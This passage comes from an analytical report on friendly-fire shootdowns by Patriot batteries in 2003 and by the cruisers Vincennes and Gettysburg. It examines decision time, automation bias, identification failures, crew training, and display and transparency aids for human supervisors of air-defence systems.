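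In the simulated naval display, people without any aid never noticed 30% of the changes that occurred while they were watching. If an operator missed the same share of errors, the chance of success would be at most 70%, even with unlimited time. With the 20 seconds available and 15 seconds to notice, it would be 12%. Trained crews should miss fewer changes, but a wrong label can be harder to find than a change.

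A proposed shot at least draws the operator's attention to the track, though not to the reason the identification might be wrong. If the system wrongly ignores a rocket, the operator may have no unmistakable sign of the error until the rocket explodes.

The NRC recognizes a similar problem in control rooms, where an indicator light may change without an alarm. Its guidance suggests stationing someone to watch the equipment or telling operators to check particular indicators frequently. A missile crew could assign someone to look for tracks that the system has ignored, but in a three-person Patriot control station that would leave two people for everything else.

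## What did the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show about crews with seconds to decide?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both shootdowns, soldiers were supervising a system that had made a mistake, but a lack of time does not fully explain either one. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The F/A-18 was hit after an officer gave an order that, by one account, was not meant as an order to fire.

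### The Tornado

The Tornado, a two-seat strike aircraft, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar began tracking the Tornado. The display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, coming directly toward the battery. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The track then met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend.

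The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, the encrypted Mode 4 and the simpler Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. It had passed a ground check before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The airmen didn't know they needed to follow the procedure for returning without IFF.

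The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighboring battery. They did not have the wider picture of the airspace that a data link would have provided.

Sources disagree about the operating mode of the battery that shot down the Tornado. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, firing unless a person stopped them. The board writes that the crew launched the missile, and it considers what would have happened if they had waited. The board had witness statements, so a person probably did fire. Both accounts could be true if the battery was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. Hawley says this of the batteries in the F/A-18 case, but no published source confirms it for the Tornado.

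### One minute or ten seconds?

The board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado "had about one minute to decide whether to engage." The ARI policy article puts the engagement at less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but gives no source. The board's figure should replace ARI's because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and British and American witness statements.

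The shorter figure is also hard to reconcile with the interceptor's flight. The Tornado was about 5.5 km up. At an assumed average speed of 1,000 m/s, the interceptor would have needed at least 5.5 seconds to reach it, even from directly below. That would leave less than 5 seconds for the system to track and classify the aircraft and query its IFF, and for the crew to decide.

ARI uses the Tornado shootdown to support its proposed five-second minimum. But the Patriot crew already had about a minute, so the rule would have made no difference.

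The minute is the time the crew had to act. The board doesn't say how many seconds passed between the symbol appearing and the launch. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so this crew may have fired well before they had to.

Within a minute, the crew could have asked the neighboring battery whether it saw a missile in the same place or whether any friendly aircraft were due back. If they had the published procedures for aircraft returning to the base, they could also have compared the track with the speed and height given there, which the Tornado was following. The board thought that a crew with a better picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft that had no working IFF.

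Even with a median recovery time of 20 seconds, the formula in the previous section gives a 99% chance of understanding a situation within 60 seconds. The Patriot crew had that long and still got it wrong. The formula applies only if the operator can see the relevant facts, but the most useful ones were missing from the crew's display.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had units switch their launchers to standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

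On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. There are two main accounts of what happened next.

The first comes from US Central Command, which ran the war. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports its findings. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defense headquarters, which labeled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself under attack. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident," and the headquarters ordered two missiles launched.

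In the second account, from Hawley, the ballistic missile on the display was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by flying into it. The seeker found White's jet instead of a missile.

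These accounts differ on what the crews saw and whether anyone decided to fire. Hawley's version explains how trained operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary does not. The Arizona Daily Star also cites a report that found frequent "ghost tracks" on Patriot screens. But Hawley described the case differently in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), where he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile.

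Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that false missile tracks can appear when two similar radars in the same operating mode track one target. If that happened here, White's jet may have helped create the false missile, though Postol calls his explanation a guess.

It would also mean that the second battery's report did little to confirm the first. Suppose each radar has a 1% chance of showing a false missile in a given period. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one period in 10,000. If the same interference affects both, that could rise to almost one in 100. The crews reasonably treated two reports as stronger evidence than one, but they could not easily tell whether the reports were independent.

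No published source says how many seconds passed between the first alert and the launch. In that time, the most useful thing for the tactical director to check was which mode the batteries were in. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor would also have helped, but the crews could not count on getting it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes lacked the links needed to share and compare tracks.

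### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defense, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why crews had not caught these errors. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

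In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley traces the problem to two causes. One is "undisciplined automation," or automating whatever can be automated, which Bainbridge had criticized 20 years earlier. The other is "automation misuse," in which crews trust the system more than its performance justifies. Hawley puts little of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them and what their commanders had encouraged.

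Hawley thinks the Army's trust in Patriot grew out of the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's apparent success against Scud missiles made Army leaders complacent. Afterwards, the Army trained Patriot crews less and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Pentagon also invested $3 billion in making Patriot, originally an anti-aircraft weapon, better at tracking and destroying ballistic missiles.

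Training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills." A crew passed by carrying out the right procedure in the right order. Such drills prepare soldiers well when the computer has identified the target correctly, but give them little practice in deciding whether it has. The British board similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms.

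Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." Suppose a crew has to approve every shot, and the computer proposes 100 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. If the crew approves all 100, the result is the same as in automatic mode. Approval makes a difference only if the crew knows enough to refuse those two, preferably without refusing many of the other 98.

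In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) say "positive human control" requires a crew to decide whether to shoot or hold fire through conscious problem solving, not uncritical acceptance of the computer's recommendation. A crew can therefore have a minute and a fire button and still not meet this standard.

Hawley was not a neutral observer. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, and recalls that a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him it had "predicted everything that happened." The Army Research Laboratory didn't publish the paper until 2005, so it is hard to check how specific the original warning was. But the diagnosis does not depend on Hawley's word alone. The British board and the Defense Science Board also criticized how the Army had trained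 its crews, although the investigators shared some of their evidence, so these findings are not entirely separate.

### What the Army changed

The most drastic change came from the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless one of its controllers approved the specific engagement. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, so it is unknown whether approval would have come in time. Hawley thinks it often would not have, and wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

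The Army also replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. An order to ready the launchers would no longer work as permission to fire. The Army added more oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement. Instructors began using scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught trainees to question the system's classification of a track.

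Changing how crews learned was harder. Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school tested a course with soldiers from an operational unit. The course used expert instructors and deliberate practice, in which people work repeatedly on specific weaknesses and get feedback. The team reported positive results on every measure, although Armed Forces Journal gives no scores. Units could then get the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

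By Hawley's account, the reforms only partly worked. The most important gain was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He doesn't say how often, so we can't tell whether they had become rarer.

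Later evidence supports Hawley on expertise. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded from a Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed also worried more about gaps in their understanding of the system than about automation bias. If they are right about their own bias, the Army has taught crews to doubt the computer better than it has taught them how to check it.

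### Which explanation fits?

The British board lists eight contributory factors without ranking them. Comparing the two cases helps to separate the main explanations.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Unlikely to be the main cause, with about a minute available | Unclear, since no decision time is public |
| Wrong classification | Yes, because the missile criteria were too broad | Yes, whether the track was false or was the jet itself |
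| Failed IFF | Yes, because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement | No published evidence of a fault on the jet |
| Isolation from other units | Probably | Not from each other, since the units shared the same error |
| Training | Yes | Probably, since the director overlooked or did not know the mode |

The evidence that IFF failure contributed to a shootdown is strongest in the Tornado case. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. But a working transponder on White's jet might not have helped if the system was following a false track elsewhere. The Defense Science Board still treated IFF as a general problem, because Mode 4 had performed badly throughout the war and in many earlier exercises.

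The first battery had too little contact with other units, but the batteries in the second case were in contact and, according to Central Command, made each other more certain of a mistake. Better communications help when they bring in different information, such as the flight plan of a returning jet, but can do harm when they only pass on the same error.

Both losses involved a wrong classification, and such errors were more dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only one in 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of all engagements because there were so few real missiles. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about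 0.2% of engagements.

The Defense Science Board thought that a largely automatic system with trusting operators would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the 2003 war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Coyle, a former Pentagon test chief, said that if crews couldn't tell missiles from aircraft, they needed much stricter rules about when to fire.

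Training helps to explain why nobody stopped the computer, but not why the computer was wrong. A wrong classification and a crew unprepared to question it explain both cases better than a shortage of time does. In the Tornado case, failed IFF and the crew's isolation also removed two chances to correct the error.

### Would more seconds have saved the aircraft?

The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited. The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, in which case the crew would not have had to identify it themselves. The board does not say how long this would have taken or whether it would have happened within the minute.

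More time would not have guaranteed that the crew would wait. A crew trained to engage early might fire after the same number of seconds whether it had one minute or two. A rule to hold fire until the last safe moment would have made better use of the existing minute, but if the object had really been an anti-radiation missile, waiting could have left the crew no chance of a second shot.

Whether more time would have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown depends on which account is right. If Hawley is right, the tactical director had not yet decided to fire, and the launch followed automatically from the director's order. More time would then have helped only if someone had used it to notice which mode the system was in. If Central Command is right, the headquarters could have used the time to ask where the returning Navy jets were. But it had grown more confident as reports came in, and another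 matching report could have made things worse by adding to that confidence.

The crew had one more chance after the launch, because a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. The Army's board of inquiry decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this finding hindsight. Central Command later announced that nobody would face discipline.

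No published source gives the interceptor's flight time. If it was 20 seconds, for example, and the director took 10 seconds to realize that an order to prepare had caused a launch, the director would have had 10 seconds left to find a reason to abort. During that time, the display still showed an incoming ballistic missile.

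## What do the USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg shootdowns show about time and understanding?

The crews of two American cruisers with the Aegis combat system have shot down aircraft they mistook for attackers. In 1988, the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner carrying about 290 people. In 2024, the USS Gettysburg destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, whose two crew members ejected. On both ships, sailors misidentified the aircraft themselves and decided to fire, so neither case is a simple failure to override a machine. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, were supervising a computer that had misclassified an aircraft.

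### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting small Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, for a short flight to Dubai. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes and witness accounts to reconstruct what happened next.

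Airliners and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and a missile hit it 7 minutes and 8 seconds later.

| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude in Aegis | In the combat information center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 | Taking off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
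| 6:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports an F-14 |
| 6:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests an airliner |
| 6:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 6:53 | 15 | 11,000 ft | Reports of falling altitude begin soon afterwards |
| 6:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship fires two missiles |

General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the decision to fire came 7 minutes and 5 seconds after detection. That would have left the missiles only three seconds to fly eight nautical miles. The launch probably came about 6 minutes and 50 seconds after detection, because the airliner covered about two nautical miles between launch and impact, which takes 19 seconds at 385 knots.

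Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout. It showed the aircraft climbing steadily and replying on IFF Mode III, which airliners use, with the code that the control tower had assigned. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft. The crew had to work that out, and they made two errors.

One error on the Vincennes began with a separate IFF (identification friend or foe) readout, which queried a fixed area until its operator moved it. The operator selected the airliner at take-off and left the readout querying Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The readout received a reply on Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far. The operator announced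 an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another sailor labeled the airliner an F-14 on the large display that the senior officers used.

The other error was about altitude. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the senior officers, began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had misread the console, or had called out the falling distance to the airliner and others took it for altitude. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment," in which someone convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. The evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

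Witnesses' memories don't help much. Several sailors recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time the ship fired or the missiles hit. According to the tapes, the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. But the tapes did not record what the captain and his senior advisers selected on their own displays.

### How long did the captain have?

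Fogarty put the time between Captain Will Rogers learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire at about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Crist wrote "some four minutes," but thought Rogers made the real decision in less than one minute, once the aircraft had come within about ten miles. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Rogers had less than five minutes. The three officers' estimates roughly agree, but Rogers spent only part of that time on the aircraft.

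Rogers considered the gunboats the most immediate danger and kept his display on them. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. He relied on an air warfare adviser beside him to tell him about the aircraft. The adviser first told him that an F-14 was approaching and not answering warnings, so Rogers started with the aircraft already identified, though its identity was what he most needed to ask about. When another officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the report.

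The crew had time to catch the altitude error. Between 16 and 12 nautical miles from the ship, the airliner climbed 1,140 feet in about 38 seconds. An officer who watched its altitude for ten seconds would have seen it rise by about 300 feet. The large displays could not show altitude, but the air warfare adviser had a readout on the console in front of him. He didn't check it because, as he told the investigators, he had "no reason to doubt" the sailors making the reports.

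Rogers had moved his best air warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left an inexperienced officer at the console that normally coordinated the ship's air defense. Crist thought this had removed a double check on the operators' reports.

Rogers still had a deadline. The aircraft was closing at more than six nautical miles a minute, and Iran had air-launched missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles. Crowe wrote that Rogers was also quickly nearing the last point at which he could use his own missiles.

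Even so, he delayed firing from 20 nautical miles, his planned range, to 10, because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. Waiting gained him about a minute and a half, but his information got worse because the false reports of a descent began during that time. Crowe estimated that the first of them came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

The senior officers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Crowe thought they probably did not, because an attacker could use an airliner's IFF code and follow its route, so correct readings would not have proved the aircraft harmless. He thought the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft much as they treated a supposed F-14. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal." Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

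Crowe is right that no single reading could have cleared the aircraft. But Rogers had already held his fire once because a piece of evidence was missing. This suggests that he was weighing the evidence and that a steady climb could have made him wait again. Fogarty also considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

Fogarty's opinion doesn't mean that Aegis in automatic mode would have spared the airliner. The system could not recognize an Airbus, so the result would have depended on which speeds, heights and headings the crew had set it to fire at.

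The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, provides a rough comparison. Its crew tracked the same aircraft during the same minutes and also heard the Vincennes report an F-14. Two of its sailors recalled identifying the aircraft as an airliner carrying pilgrims. The captain of the Sides did not work out what it was, but he correctly judged that it was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, was sending out no radar signals and, if it was an F-14, had little ability to attack ships.

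The captain of the Sides had an easier problem, since his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading toward it. But the comparison shows that someone could interpret the track correctly in the time available. The two sailors said they had told their own tactical action officer about the airliner, but the officer did not recall hearing it. The Vincennes never received their assessment.

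### What the Gettysburg's crew did not know

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, after American jets had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, the cruiser fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Marine Corps Times, citing a Navy investigation released in December 2025, places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC on December 21. One missile destroyed a jet just after its crew had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The Gettysburg tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

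The Gettysburg's crew had been losing track of friendly aircraft for much longer than the few minutes before the launch. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships. The crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

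Equipment problems made this worse. Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down on the Gettysburg from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Marine Corps Times. The IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a War Zone article, describes old IFF data that stayed on the screen and replies that the system did not match to the right tracks. The ship also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead had a fault.

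The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets came back, a new watch was taking over in the combat information center. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Sailors on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when "unknown" tracks appeared, they took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired earlier.

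Knowing that the IFF was faulty would have changed what the missing replies meant. Suppose an unknown track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile before the query, and that a missile never replies.

| State of the IFF (illustration) | Friendly jets that reply | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 98% | about 2% |
| Faulty | 50% | about 33% |
| Not working at all | 0% | 50% |

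An operator who believes the system is working will treat silence as strong evidence of a missile. If the system is faulty, a third of the silent tracks in this example are friendly. Querying the aircraft again would not reveal the mistake, and further silence might make the operator more confident.

The investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it." They also found that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident," according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

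That finding covers the whole group, not just the captain, and the investigators made it with hindsight. The press accounts don't include the number of seconds between the first jet appearing as a threat and the launch. The captain may have had much less time than the sailors who could have warned him.

His team also had more to recover than the people in the naval display experiment, who lost sight of a working display for two minutes at most. The Gettysburg's watch team had never properly learned the return plan, and they could not learn it by looking harder at the screen. Somebody had to ask the carrier which jets were still in the air and find out that the IFF was unreliable. A cruiser's new watch, like Bainbridge's plant operators, would need time before its shift to learn what the previous watch knew.

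### Five minutes without a cease-fire

According to Marine Corps Times, the first sign of trouble on the strike group's staff came at 11:25, when the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the display had shown as an enemy cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer running the staff's watch, gave no order to hold fire or break off the engagement.

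The second missile left the Gettysburg within about a minute of the first, so an order to prevent that launch had to reach the ship in less time than that. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped that launch. Both missiles had finished their flights long before the five minutes ended, but an order at that point would still have protected the third jet and any others coming back.

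The delay shows how slowly a group of people can respond even after someone has told them what is wrong, but not why. The battle watch captain may not have understood the message, may have doubted it, or may have assumed that the Gettysburg's crew would act. The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so other people had probably tried to stop the shooting before the staff gave any order.

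It is also unclear whether anybody intervened to stop the second missile in flight. The Washington Times writes that it "deactivated before impact," which could mean that somebody on the ship aborted it. But what the jet's crew experienced sounds more like a near miss. They had lit their afterburners to outrun the missile, and they saw its motor burn out, felt their aircraft shake as it passed and watched it explode in the water.

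Official explanations differ in how much they say about equipment. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for speaking up when a senior officer is about to make a mistake. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes the IFF malfunction. The jets probably lost their friendly labels because of the equipment faults, and nobody restored the labels because of the failures in training and backup.

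Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also criticized the Gettysburg's sailors for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Vincennes crew mistakenly accepted spoken reports that contradicted what their ship's systems showed. Telling crews to trust the computer more would have helped on the Vincennes in 1988 but done harm on the Gettysburg in 2024. Both crews needed to know which reading was reliable at that moment.

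### The engagements that went right

Other crews in the Red Sea have performed well with far less time, sometimes only the 9 to 15 seconds that Vice Admiral Cooper described. Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to engage Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg incident, and more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting. These figures don't give a success rate because they don't include the number of successful interceptions. But the USS Carney alone carried out 51 engagements, and on the night of the shootdown, the Truman's strike group destroyed two cruise missiles and two drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

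The fastest threats are also the easiest to recognize, so combat records don't show that crews do better with less time. A fair test would compare crews given different amounts of time to identify the same kind of track, and the records don't provide that comparison.

Studying only the disasters introduces another bias. Crews usually have minutes to decide about a friendly aircraft, so those cases can account for most mistaken shootdowns even if the risk in each is small. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers.

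| Illustration | Under a minute to decide | Several minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft that a crew has to identify | 100 | 2,000 |
| Mistaken shootdowns | 2 | 4 |
| Risk for each aircraft | 2% | 0.2% |

Here, a shortage of time makes a mistake ten times as likely. An investigator who read only the six accident reports might wrongly conclude that time hardly matters, because the crew had several minutes in four of them. The Vincennes and Gettysburg cases show that a crew can make the wrong decision even when it has minutes, but they don't show how often crews make mistakes because they have only seconds.

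The same bias affects the other explanations. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem existed "across the board," not just on cruisers. If so, many ships had a similar fault and did not shoot down a friendly jet. The fault may have raised the risk considerably, but it was not enough to cause a shootdown by itself. To measure its effect, investigators would need to know how often IFF failed on nights without a shootdown.

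Crews can also fail to defend against a real attack, as happened when Iraq mistakenly attacked the American frigate USS Stark in May 1987. The Navy's rules afterwards stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and Fogarty lists the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Someone who studied only the Stark would probably tell crews to fire sooner, the opposite of what they would advise after studying only the Vincennes.

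The 2026 losses add little to this comparison. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down the F-16 lost on December 4. It attributes the loss of three F-15Es in March to Kuwaiti air defenses, but doesn't describe what the air defense crews saw or how long they had.

The successes are weak evidence that the crews could tell threats from friendly aircraft. A crew that fired at every fast inbound track would have a perfect record until a friendly jet flew the same path. Its successes would show only that it could act in time. Correct decisions to hold fire are better evidence of understanding, but news reports rarely cover them.

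According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the Gulf region challenged aircraft or vessels by radio 150 times between June 2 and July 2, 1988, and he records no shootdown among those cases. Iranian military aircraft received 125 of the challenges and airliners only two. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control center in the region in one week that July. A crew that learned from its own challenges would expect a military aircraft, even though most of the aircraft around it were airliners.

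## Can displays, training or rules set in advance make up for the lost time?

Displays, training and rules set in advance can partly make up for the lost time. In one naval simulation, a better display saved people 13 seconds, and a distant sensor can add more time than that. Rules set in advance save the most time because nobody has to make a decision once the threat appears, but somebody has to notice when the rules no longer fit. No published test has timed a missile crew using any of these remedies, so the evidence consists of arithmetic and simulations with other people.

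### Showing the operator what changed

The largest measured time saving comes from the naval display experiment in which people watched about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes. St. John and colleagues gave one group a table listing each change with its time, the aircraft and a short description. Selecting a line highlighted the aircraft on the map. Another group had an instant replay of the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed.

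| Display | Time to report a change seen live | Time to report a change during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 17 s | 23 s |
| Map with instant replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| Map with change table | 1 s | 10 s |

The table saved people 13 seconds after an interruption, and those who had it missed no changes. Replay was worse than no aid, because people had to watch it and still spot the change themselves. Yet they used it more than 30 times in each 15-minute scenario, and did not use it less with experience. A crew's willingness to use a display is therefore weak evidence that it works.

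Another group saw red markers on the aircraft that had changed. This group missed few changes but made the most errors, because they knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how. If an alert only draws attention to a track, the operator still has to work out what changed.

If the 23 and 10 seconds were median recovery times, with the spread of 0.5 used earlier, the 13-second reduction would raise the chance of finishing within 12 seconds from about 10% to 64%.

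*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) found that similar aids can also slow people down. On a simulated frigate, 62 students had to classify aircraft, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and shoot them down, all at the same time. After a 24-second interruption, students without an aid took 2.1 seconds to make their first action, compared with 2.6 seconds for those with a change table and 3.0 seconds for those with a display that placed each aircraft on a timeline. Students with the change table also reported a higher mental load, and looked at the table for only about 5% of the 40 seconds after the interruption.

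The table had little chance to help in this experiment because the screen never showed more than ten aircraft and none of them became hostile during the interruption. The half-second delay was also in takeover time, whereas the 13 seconds is closer to recovery time. The two results are compatible if a change table helps someone who mainly watches a crowded map but burdens someone who is also classifying and shooting. A crew could give the table to one member, although a Patriot station has only three people.

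St. John and Smallman describe another display, which faded the symbols of aircraft that simple rules rated as less threatening, and report that performance improved substantially. But if the rules rated an incoming missile as harmless, the display would fade that too. A change table has a similar limit, because a track mislabeled from the start may never produce a change to list.

### Explaining the machine's advice

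An operator who can see why the computer called a track hostile might check the reason faster than they could work it out alone. Experiments with other kinds of advice give this some support. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose an uncrewed vehicle for each of 200 missions with help from an automated adviser that was right 75% of the time. The students decided faster and more accurately when the adviser showed how it had made its calculations and what outcome it predicted.

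Telling students how confident the adviser was had no overall benefit. When the adviser reported lower confidence, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, including good advice. The equivalent in a missile engagement would be an operator hesitating over a real missile because the computer reported only "somewhat" high confidence.

Explanations can also be too persuasive. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in two of their group's earlier experiments, explanations made people more inclined to agree with the machine, and helped them more in accepting correct advice than in rejecting wrong advice. When a machine labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, the operator has to reject the label.

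Few of these experiments gave people as little time as a missile attack does. The closest is *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, in which people had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice. They were less accurate with 12 seconds, which is within the 9 to 15 seconds that destroyer captains report. Fuller explanations improved accuracy, so people can evidently use some extra information even in that little time.

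A review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that giving people more information about the automation had mixed effects on how fast they responded. They responded faster in some experiments but more slowly in one, where they evaluated an automated agent's plans for several uncrewed vehicles. Only four of the 17 experiments used people classed as experts in the review, and in two of those the experts were car drivers.

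Hiding the machine's recommendation to make operators think for themselves doesn't look like a good way to save time either. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that people decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation than without. Additional information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

### Warning about a failing sensor

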